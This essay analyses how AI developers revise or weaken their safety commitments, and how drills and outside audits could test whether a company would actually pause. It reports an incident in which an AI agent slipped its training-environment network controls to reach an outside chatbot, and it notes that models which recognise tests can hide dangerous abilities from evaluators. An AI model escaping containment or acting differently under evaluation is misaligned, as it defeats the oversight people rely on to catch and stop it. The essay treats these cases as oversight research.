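A company can weaken a tripwire it wrote, even if its tests are good and its staff are practised. An AI developer can usually change its safety policy with its board's approval, and it has more reason to do so as a threshold gets closer. Economists have studied the same weakness in government promises since the 1970s, and Congress has repealed, ignored or waived several triggers it had written into law.

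### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, and the government would have no houses to protect. But once a town stands on the plain, protecting it is better than letting it flood, so the government builds the levees. People who foresee this build on the plain from the start.

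Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best in advance but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen even if the government's values stay the same and it learns nothing new. The promise was useful because it influenced what other people did beforehand, and that benefit is in the past by the time the promise falls due.

An AI developer that promises to pause if a model reaches a dangerous capability gets much of the benefit early. The promise may attract staff who care about safety, reassure legislators and encourage rivals to make similar promises. When a model finally crosses the threshold, the developer has already had most of those benefits but still faces the losses from pausing. However, breaking its word could damage its reputation, a risk the flood plain example leaves out.

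### When an early revision is cheapest

Suppose a company would lose 100 units of value by honouring a promise to pause, and 60, in lost trust, by openly breaking it. It would lose only 10 by rewriting the promise early, because people object less to a reasoned revision than to a broken promise. Let p be the chance that a model triggers the promise during the company's planning period.

If that happens while the old promise is in force, the company will break it, since 60 is less than 100. Leaving the promise alone therefore has an expected cost of 60p, while revising it costs 10 for certain. Revision is cheaper when

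60p > 10, so p > 1/6.

The company keeps its promise only while it is unlikely to have to act on it. If the chance of crossing the tripwire is 3 per cent a year, the cumulative chance reaches about one in six after six years. At 10 per cent a year, it passes that level within two years.

In general, revising a promise is worthwhile once p exceeds the cost of revising it divided by either the cost of honouring it or the cost of breaking it, whichever is lower. The table shows what happens when one or more of these costs change.

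| Case | Honour | Break | Revise | Revision pays once p passes | If a crossing comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 10 | 1 in 6 | Company breaks the promise |
| Revision costs more | 100 | 60 | 30 | 1 in 2 | Company breaks the promise |
| Breach costs more | 100 | 150 | 10 | 1 in 10 | Company honours it |
| Both cost more | 100 | 150 | 100 | Never | Company honours it |
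| Safeguards built early | 20 | 60 | 10 | 1 in 2 | Company honours it |

Heavier penalties for breach make the company honour a promise that is still in force when the tripwire is crossed, but they also give it a reason to revise the promise sooner. Only making revision harder mostly preserves a promise that the company will break. Building the safeguards in advance makes the company less likely to revise or break the promise, because a pause is short if the safeguards are nearly ready.

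Kydland and Prescott suggested another remedy, which was to let new policy rules take effect only after two years. In the starting case, let q be the chance that the crossing comes during this notice period, when the old promise still applies. Revising now costs 10 + 60q, so the company gains only if p − q is more than one in six. If p, the total chance of a crossing, is 50 per cent and q is 40 per cent, the company gains nothing by revising. But a bad rule also stays in force for two years, a very long time in AI.

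The model omits a less visible way to avoid a commitment, which is to decide that the threshold has not been crossed. When test results are ambiguous, this may have few consequences for the company. By making it harder both to break and to revise the commitment, a company puts more pressure on the people who interpret the tests.

### Triggers that Congress disarmed

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. If officials projected that spending per patient would grow faster than a set target, the board had to propose savings, which the health secretary would carry out unless Congress passed equivalent ones. Spending grew slowly enough that the projections stayed below the target, and nobody ever served on the board.

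The law was designed to make repeal difficult. It gave Congress one special procedure for abolishing the board, which was available only in 2017 and required three-fifths of both houses. Congress did not use it, and instead abolished the board in an ordinary budget law in February 2018. Medicare's trustees had projected the previous summer that the trigger would first be met in 2021. This timing is what the model predicts, but it does not prove that members were avoiding the cuts, because many had objected from the beginning to giving an unelected board this power. The repeal also shows how little a legislature can do to protect a rule from later legislatures.

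A 2003 law took a weaker approach. If Medicare's trustees project two years in a row that general taxation will soon pay for more than 45 per cent of the programme, they issue a funding warning. The president must then propose a bill, which Congress must consider quickly. The trustees issued the first warning in 2007, and President Bush sent a bill in February 2008. That July the House voted to switch off its own deadline for dealing with the bill. The trustees have issued many more warnings since, as the law intended, but it requires Congress only to consider a bill, and Congress has never passed one in response.

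The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 is much harsher. If the laws Congress passes would together increase the deficit, the president must order automatic cuts to Medicare and various other programmes. The 2017 tax cuts would have required about $136 billion of these cuts in the first year, but President Trump signed a waiver on the same day as the tax cuts. Congress also twice postponed the cuts due after the 2021 pandemic relief law. In the act's first fifteen years, no president ordered cuts under it.

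Automatic spending cuts took effect in March 2013 under the Budget Control Act of 2011. Its drafters had made the cuts unpleasant to both parties to force a deal, but the parties failed to agree on a replacement. That December, they agreed to soften the cuts. A trigger can therefore hold for a while because nobody can assemble the votes to stop it, but an AI company's board rarely has trouble assembling them.

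### A banking rule that regulators followed

In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Most of them lost more money, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a system that ties a regulator's duties to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

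The restrictions tighten as capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of assets, the regulator generally has 90 days to place the bank in receivership or conservatorship, which takes it out of its owners' control. The regulator can do something else only if it documents why that would work better and the deposit insurer agrees.

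The rule was severely tested between 2008 and 2012, when 465 insured banks failed, but Congress left the system in place. Several features probably helped. The losses fell on the banks' owners rather than on the regulators who enforced the rule. Regulators also had a published number to act on and had to justify any exception in writing. Most of the failed banks were small, so few owners had the influence to change a national law. The government rescued the largest banks with public money instead.

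The rule did not achieve its main aim of closing banks before they cost the insurance fund money. GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process for low capital since 2008 and then failed had caused a loss. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through it. Capital was a lagging indicator. By the time it fell far enough to trigger action, the bad loans were already on the books, so regulators could follow the rule and still act too late.

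An AI developer's voluntary policy has almost none of these protections. The company that must pause also interprets the tests, bears the cost and can rewrite the rule.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic still described the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic wrote of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

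At the higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends much more than it plans to do itself. If a model could help a well-supported team create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that such teams could neither misuse the model nor steal it. That would probably require security able to withstand state-backed hackers. Anthropic already has ASL-3 protections, and its own plan is to extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. The goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are public but nonbinding, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress towards them.

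Anthropic gave several reasons besides the ambiguity of its test results. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels, and Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strictest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. Its underlying worry was that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

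Karnofsky, an early proponent of if-then commitments, later led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote in a personal capacity that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, potentially lasting years, and he thought a pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Strict promises can thus push a company to conclude that a threshold hasn't been crossed, a serious drawback that the simple model omits.

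Karnofsky began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and described the process as long and effortful. He rejected waiting until the last possible moment, partly because a late change would send a much worse signal to other companies. He would like future revisions to meet some friction, but less than this one did.

Anthropic has since published four more versions, which strengthen some commitments and weaken others. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, the power to demand outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it redacts a public report, but it also stopped promising to show the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, and now requires only that at least 200 employees see it. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest listed when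 Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

Some changes are hard to classify as loosening or tightening. Version 3.0's threshold for new biological weapons described a model that could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Since May 2026, the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is a harder test, but damage comparable to Covid-19 is now enough.

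### Clauses about competitors

A company can also keep its promise but add an exception for cases where rivals behave worse. Anthropic had one from the start, in a footnote that many readers seem to have overlooked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund traced how the exception changed. OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025.

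| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor likely to cause imminent global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, while making the case for government action |
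| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards, under three conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Must delay as needed to meet a higher standard |

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

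Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of these conditions, because it gives outsiders something to object to. The condition about overall risk gets easier to satisfy as more companies lapse, since a fifth poorly protected model adds less danger than the first. The requirement to stay more protective than the worst rival prevents OpenAI from matching it, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards to just above that rival's level. OpenAI makes all these judgements itself, although it may know little about the other company. Karnofsky raised that difficulty about Anthropic's own commitments, saying that developers find it very hard to learn what safeguards their rivals have, or even how capable their rivals' in-house models are.

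According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. Its 2026 version starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if others do well or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. The two approaches can lead to the same result when everyone knows what everyone else is doing. When nobody is sure, the starting rule stays in force, and that rule is now the weaker one.

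In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks its framework tracks and dropped an earlier promise to hold safety drills. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It had only just announced a revision when it declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

### Retreat, or honesty about limits

Critics see this as a record of companies removing commitments as they become burdensome. The order of events at Anthropic supports this view. It replaced its policy two weeks after conceding that it was getting harder to rule out crossing its threshold for automating entry-level research. The new policy dropped that threshold and the attached duty to make an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable. If a "reasonable probability" of crossing the higher thresholds means anything above one in six, the simple model predicts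 a revision at about that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even then.

Defenders reply that the old promise was never going to work. Williams and Freund saw three choices for Anthropic. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later use its exception, or drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the last because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, and they still thought it made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they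 valued the new reports, especially because these cover models used only inside the company.

If Williams and Freund are right about that, the public did not lose a pause when Anthropic rewrote the policy. But the rewrite spared Anthropic the embarrassment of breaking its word, and fear of that embarrassment was a large part of the pressure the promise put on the company. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse much stronger than they would have been without it. He thinks an ambitious but achievable goal can create similar pressure, just as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

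There is some early evidence that a nonbinding goal can get work done. One of Anthropic's roadmap goals was to build an automated system at least as good at finding ways around the company's weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal itself and was moderately confident of meeting it, so this success doesn't show that a nonbinding goal would survive a conflict with a product launch.

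According to a stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than waiting for a current model to cross the threshold. Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier once crossing a threshold no longer had drastic consequences. Critics can fairly answer that it was easier because crossing this one required Anthropic to do little beyond the plans it had already published.

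Later that month the company delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company may therefore still slow down without a firm duty to pause, though outsiders could not have counted on the delay.

### Telling correction from evasion

The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. A company that wants to escape a promise will revise it as the threshold approaches, but so will a company that tries in good faith to prepare and finds the requirement impossible or badly drafted.

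Anthropic's research threshold shows the difficulty. On 8 July 2026, the company changed the threshold so that AI greatly speeding up research would no longer count if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met under the same wording four months after the change, which makes it less likely that the change was an attempt to avoid that finding. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it.

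A better check would be for a company to publish, for a year after each revision, whether its newest model would have crossed the previous threshold and what the company would then have had to do. If no model would have crossed it, the revision probably did not help the company avoid any requirements. The company has more to explain if a model would have crossed within weeks of the change. This check takes little extra work when the tests already exist. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with the changes marked, so outsiders can do part of this check themselves, but they lack the unpublished test results.

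*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum post, goes further and proposes that companies act as if they had written commitments several years ago and honour those. This would guard against standards that slip a little each year. However, companies and their critics would guess differently about what the companies would have promised, so the actual text of an old policy is a firmer baseline.

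The direction of a policy's changes also helps show whether they are honest corrections. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a policy, eight loosening changes in a row would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added thresholds in March 2025 and strengthened outside review in April 2026, but it narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and withdrew its implied promise to pause in 2026. Each change also needs a weight, because a simple count treats a new reporting rule as equal to a withdrawn promise to pause. If the first policy was too strict, even honest corrections would mostly loosen it.

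The reason a company gives for loosening a rule can be tested later. If it says it cannot act alone because rivals are careless, it should restore the stricter rule when they improve, as Anthropic's 2026 clause partly requires. It should also press for laws that would bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had done less to press for such laws than its own reasoning called for. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include limits on the speed of AI development, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

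Companies could make all of these checks easier by announcing changes in advance. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the notice period can be zero. Ninety days would give outsiders time to compare the drafts and ask for results under the old wording. Changes that only tighten the policy could be exempt. Anthropic could try this soon, because it plans a new framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

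## Drills

Even if a company doesn't weaken its promise, it still has to carry it out, and most of the people involved will be doing so for the first time. A drill lets them practise when a mistake does little harm. Drills matter most for the decision link, which automated tests cannot check.

### From tabletop to unannounced exercise

Emergency planners distinguish between exercises in which people discuss what they would do and exercises in which they do it. The cheapest kind is the tabletop exercise, in which people discuss an imagined emergency, usually for a few hours. In a functional exercise, staff send real messages and make decisions under time pressure, but only pretend to carry out the orders. In a full-scale exercise, they carry out the orders too. Organisers can hold any of these without warning, which also tests whether they can reach the right people outside working hours.

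| Drill | Detection | Decision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Not tested, because the organiser hands out the result | Shows whether people know their roles and agree on the rules | Discussed only |
| Functional | Tested if the organiser plants a result in the real test system | Tested against the clock | Tested up to the giving of orders |
| Full-scale | Tested if the organiser plants a result in the real test system | Tested against the clock | Tested, for example by stopping a running job |
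| Unannounced | Also shows whether anyone notices without prompting | Also shows whether decision-makers or their deputies can be found | Also shows whether the staff on duty can act alone |

A tabletop exercise is a sensible start. If two executives each believe the other has the authority to halt training, an hour of discussion will reveal it. But participants tend to assume that phones work, passwords are current and colleagues reply, and only a live exercise tests those assumptions.

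### Rehearsing a halt

Suppose a company has promised to halt development if a model can fully automate AI research, and wants to run a drill to find out whether it could actually stop. The organiser should come from outside the testing team. Two other people know about the drill, and either can call it off. Before it starts, the three of them write down that success means reaching a decision within 24 hours of the result and stopping all affected work within an hour of the order.

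To run a drill, the organiser could alter one of the week's test scores so that it exceeds the threshold, which would test whether anyone reads and reports it. The organiser could instead put a model with a deliberately hidden ability into the testing queue. This is harder, but it also tests whether the staff can find the ability.

A tester notices the score at half past eleven, spends the afternoon rerunning the test, and reports it at six. The chair of the company's safety advisory group is on a flight, and the deputy lacks permission to open the results. The group receives the results on Wednesday morning and meets at one o'clock.

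The organiser presents the meeting with some awkward facts. A launch is nine days away, a rival has just released a similar model, and there is a one-in-five chance that the score comes from a fault in the test. The head of product asks for another week of testing. This request is the most useful part of the drill, because the group must decide whether work continues during that week, and the policy may not cover the question. At three o'clock the chief executive signs a halt order.

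Engineers report at 3:50 that everything has stopped. Someone who neither gave nor carried out the order to stop then checks the computers directly, and at 5:00 finds that a job in a second data centre has restarted automatically. Engineers stop it at 5:10.

The company has failed on both measures, because the decision took 30 hours and work continued for more than two hours after the order. The organiser's record should list each fault with the delay it caused, a named person to fix it and a date for repeating the failed step. Giving the deputy access takes a few minutes, but deciding whether work continues while testers check a result is much harder, and it is far better to argue about that before a real crossing.

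If participants don't know that they are in a drill, a false report that a model has crossed a tripwire could reach journalists or investors. To reduce this risk, the organiser might wait until the testers have reported their result before telling them it is a drill, then tell the executives at the start of their meeting. This makes the meeting less realistic, but the executives can still argue in earnest.

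### What exercises have achieved elsewhere

The research on emergency exercises is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 21 studies, most of them about disaster drills. The drills familiarised staff with procedures and exposed problems in command, communications, triage and security. But most of the studies had significant design weaknesses, and the review found too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about how well any particular method worked.

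That result is more favorable to drills than it may look. Showing that drills improve performance in a later disaster requires a comparison group and a disaster, whereas a written record is enough to show that a drill found a broken radio.

American nuclear plants have gone furthest in grading their exercises. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules revised in 2011, each plant had to hold a major exercise every two years. Staff had 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the evidence was available, and another 15 after declaring it to notify state and local authorities. The commission graded decisions as well as equipment, tracking how often staff were accurate and on time in classifying emergencies, notifying authorities and advising on how to protect the public. If a plant's success rate over two years fell below 90 per cent, the commission increased its oversight.

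The rules also required plants to vary their scenarios and to include some with little or no release of radiation. If every exercise ended in the worst category, staff could learn to declare it out of habit. An AI developer's drills should likewise include some alarming results that come from a faulty test, where the right decision is to carry on.

Nobody knows how well the nuclear grades predict performance in a major accident, because no American plant has had one since Three Mile Island in 1979. Software companies have more evidence of how well drills predict performance, since their systems fail more often. Kripa Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes the disaster test that Google has run annually since 2006. Over several days, staff deliberately break the company's systems and also test its business procedures.

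Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to deal with the consequences. It later rehearsed the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud, which hosts its service. When part of that cloud did fail in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption. In its own account, *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015), the company credits these exercises.

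The comparison with AI is closest for the response link. Netflix can switch off a server every day and learn something each time, partly because losing one server matters little. But companies rarely decide to halt their most valuable project, and the people making that decision may have staked their careers on it.

### Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for a fictional Hurricane Pam that would flood New Orleans and leave hundreds of thousands of people homeless. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the planning, which used a very good scenario and was more like a long tabletop exercise than a live test.

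The Senate report *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) found that FEMA had postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money and that the plan resulting from the exercise was unfinished when Katrina struck. Planners knew that about 100,000 residents had no car, but nobody had finished arranging transport for them. Louisiana still used some of the exercise's ideas, including temporary medical sites for people rescued from the flood.

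The British government's Exercise Cygnus had a similar history. Over three days in October 2016, about 950 people rehearsed the response to a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for one, and set out 22 lessons. Most had not been fully implemented when Covid-19 arrived. Officials had moved to other work, including preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The exercise did lead them to draft emergency legislation, which became a basis for the Coronavirus Act of 2020.

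Exercise Cygnus simulated a flu pandemic, so acting on all 22 of its lessons would not have fully prepared Britain for Covid-19. But some of the weaknesses it exposed, such as the limited capacity of social care, matter in both kinds of pandemic.

Both exercises found real faults, many of which the organisations then failed to fix. The number of drills a company holds is therefore a poor measure of its readiness. A company would be more informative if it reported how many faults its drills found, how many it has fixed and retested, and how long the oldest unfixed fault has been open. The nuclear rules required plants to correct any weakness an exercise exposed. An AI developer could adopt the same rule and require its chief executive to sign any decision to leave a fault unfixed.

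### How little three clean drills prove

A company that has held three drills without a failure may feel well prepared. Suppose each drill has the same probability p of failing, and the drills are independent. The probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

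(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3, this gives p = 0.63, so three successes in a row are compatible with a chain that fails 63 per cent of the time. When n is large, p is small and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the limit is then roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Successful drills, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate (95% confidence) | 3/n |
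|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The 63 per cent is an upper limit on the failure rate. The average estimate after three successes would be lower, at 20 per cent, if every rate had seemed equally likely beforehand. Still, a chain that fails three times in ten would pass three drills in a row about a third of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, a company would need 29 consecutive successes, which would take more than seven years of quarterly drills. The staff, models and procedures would have changed several times by then, so the early successes would be weak evidence of how the current chain performs.

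A company can learn faster by rehearsing easily tested steps more often than the whole chain. It could page a randomly chosen decision-maker once a week and record whether that person, or a deputy, replied within 15 minutes. After a year without a miss, it could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for that step was below about 6 per cent. It could also test the halt order on small jobs every day.

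Recording how long the decision took also gives more information than recording only whether the drill passed. If the decision took 6 hours in the first drill, 11 in the second and 20 in the third, all three would meet a 24-hour limit, but the trend would be worth investigating.

All these calculations assume that a drill can reveal the fault. Even a hundred tabletop exercises would not expose a job that restarts itself after being stopped, because nobody in a tabletop exercise actually tries to stop a job.

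### Drills at OpenAI and Anthropic

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework (OpenAI, 2023) recommended that the company's Safety Advisory Group call for drills at least once a year, to build "muscle memory" for emergencies that develop quickly. The drills were meant to help the company work out its default responses, which a filter test cannot do, and how to stress-test those responses against the pressures of its own business and culture.

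The April 2025 version gave drills a lower priority. In one line of its list of changes, OpenAI said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards, which means having people or programs attack them to find weaknesses.

Red-teaming can produce many more results than drills. If a thousand varied attacks all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate of such attacks below about 0.3 per cent, while an annual drill gives one result a year. The attacks can also change every week. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended the approach to the controls that confine models during training, with its strongest models continually trying to break through them.

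Besides testing filters, the methods OpenAI listed in 2025 for checking its safeguards include measuring how quickly its human monitoring teams act, how long it takes to fix a newly discovered way around a safeguard, and whether people who receive a warning about an AI agent understand it and respond before serious harm occurs. Together, these measurements could test much of the response link.

None of them tests the decision to halt. A red team can report that it got past a filter, but it doesn't learn whether the advisory group would recommend a halt, whether the chief executive would accept the recommendation, or whether the board would use its power to reverse a bad decision. The 2025 framework keeps a fast track for urgent cases, in which the group's chair should coordinate an immediate reaction with the company's leaders, but it has no schedule for practising this. Members of the group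 serve one-year terms, which the leaders can renew, so a new member could serve a full term without rehearsing an emergency.

Three declared crossings in 2026 have arguably given OpenAI's advisory group plenty of real practice. But a company can't choose when real decisions happen or repeat a step that went badly, as it can in a drill. A drill can also present a case that has not yet arisen, such as a crossing discovered on the morning of a launch.

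Anthropic made a more specific promise. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to write procedures for three kinds of incident and run exercises to make sure it was ready for them: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe weakness in a released model that might require the company to restrict access. The policy also committed Anthropic to warn people inside the company that such pauses could happen.

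The governance commitments in version 3.4, from July 2026, do not include the exercises. Anthropic kept a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows the main procedures. It may well still rehearse security incidents, as many large companies do, but those commitments no longer contain a promise to do so that outsiders could check.

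Anthropic's policy no longer contains a general promise to pause, so dropping the pause exercise makes some sense. But the company still commits to delaying development under certain conditions and may choose to pause in others. Its staff would need to know how to stop work in either case, so they need the practice almost as much as they would under a general promise.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

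On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent used a gap in the network controls around its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agent had been getting answers for about 12 minutes when an alert went off. Someone on the staff took three minutes to acknowledge the alert. An automatic stop should then have ended the training run, but it failed, and staff had to end the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

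In August, OpenAI had said that teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was a false positive. The September run continued for about five times that long. Full-scale drills are meant to find hidden faults like the broken automatic stop. If someone had planted an alert on a harmless training run a month earlier, OpenAI might have discovered the fault without an agent being on the internet.

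In November, OpenAI announced a much faster way to stop research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that tracks work across the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, model output stops. This is good design for standby equipment because a complete breakdown is obvious at once. A smaller fault, such as one job losing its connection to the system, could stay hidden until someone tried to stop that job.

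The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so they exclude the time people take to read an alert, find someone with authority and agree to stop. In the invented drill, where the decision took 30 hours, cutting the stopping time to 35 seconds would have shortened the whole process by about 7 per cent.

Halting output is also narrower than halting development, which OpenAI's framework requires at its Critical level. A company could stop every running model and still prepare data for the next one. A drill for halting development would have to establish which work must stop and who may restart it.

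On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works, as Stan reported. Checking the switch alone would test only the response, so officials would learn more if the same exercise also required someone to decide to use it.

### Staging, cost and false alarms

Critics of drills often complain that organisers stage them to succeed. A famous example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military war game that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise, so the American side's final victory proved very little. The organisers did have some reason to continue, because thousands of people were waiting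 to practise other things.

An AI developer can reduce this problem by letting an outsider write the scenario, setting the pass marks beforehand, and recording the first result even if it then restarts the exercise. But an executive who halts an imaginary launch still gives up nothing, so the decision is weak evidence of what that executive would do with billions of dollars at stake. The drill can still show that the company is able to halt a launch, so the company can't later use not knowing how as an excuse.

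If a training run uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, stopping it for an hour wastes about $40,000 of computing, so quarterly one-hour drills would waste $160,000 a year. Restarting the run adds to the cost, as does the time of senior staff, which is probably the scarcer resource. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Drills would add little to a safety budget of that size. A company can also start with a minor run and leave its most valuable one alone until the procedure works.

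False alarms are a more serious danger. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency held an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also said "this is not a drill". One employee thought the attack was real and sent an alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, partly because it had no message ready.

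The accident shows why an unannounced drill needs limits. The organiser should ensure that a planted result cannot trigger a public statement or the deletion of a model's weights, and should prepare a cancellation message before the drill begins. Two people should have to approve any step that would be hard to reverse. These precautions are also useful outside drills, since a real test result can be wrong.

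Frequent drills could also teach staff to ignore alarms. If a company holds four drills a year and a real crossing happens once every two years, a tester who assumes that every alarming score is a drill will be right eight times out of nine. The company can prevent this by requiring testers to report every alarming score at once, without first trying to find out whether it is a drill.

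## Audits

Even when a company runs honest drills, outsiders have to take its word for the results unless an outside auditor can check them. While a threshold is uncrossed, an auditor can assess whether the policy would keep people safe if the company followed it, whether staff are following it, and whether the company is right that no model has crossed the threshold. Each of these questions needs different evidence.

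| What the auditor checks | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is adequate | The text, the company's account of how harm could occur, practice in other companies and industries | Mostly public documents, plus unpublished security plans |
| Staff followed its steps | Dated test records, minutes, approvals, logs of who opened the weights | Internal files and private interviews with staff |
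| "Not crossed" is justified | Raw test transcripts, elicitation methods, records from training and in-house use | The model itself, ideally a version that doesn't refuse, with time and computing power for new tests |

A good result on one audit question is little evidence about the others. A compliance audit, for example, is an independent check of whether a developer did what its policy says. Suppose the policy requires a biology test every six months and sets the warning level at 50 points. The auditor finds that staff ran the test on time, scored the model at 41 and filed the result correctly, so the developer passes. But if the testers used weak prompts, the score may be too low and the model may already have crossed the threshold.

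Checking the conclusion takes the most access, and auditors often get less than they need. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. It called the assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed it off. An auditor who relies mainly on a company's account can spot contradictions in it but will struggle to notice omissions.

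Rerunning the company's tests is not enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. An auditor who repeats a test that the model recognises will probably get the same misleading score. Records of in-house use are valuable because they show the model doing real work.

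### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the best experiment on what makes auditors honest, which took place in Gujarat, in western India. The state required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

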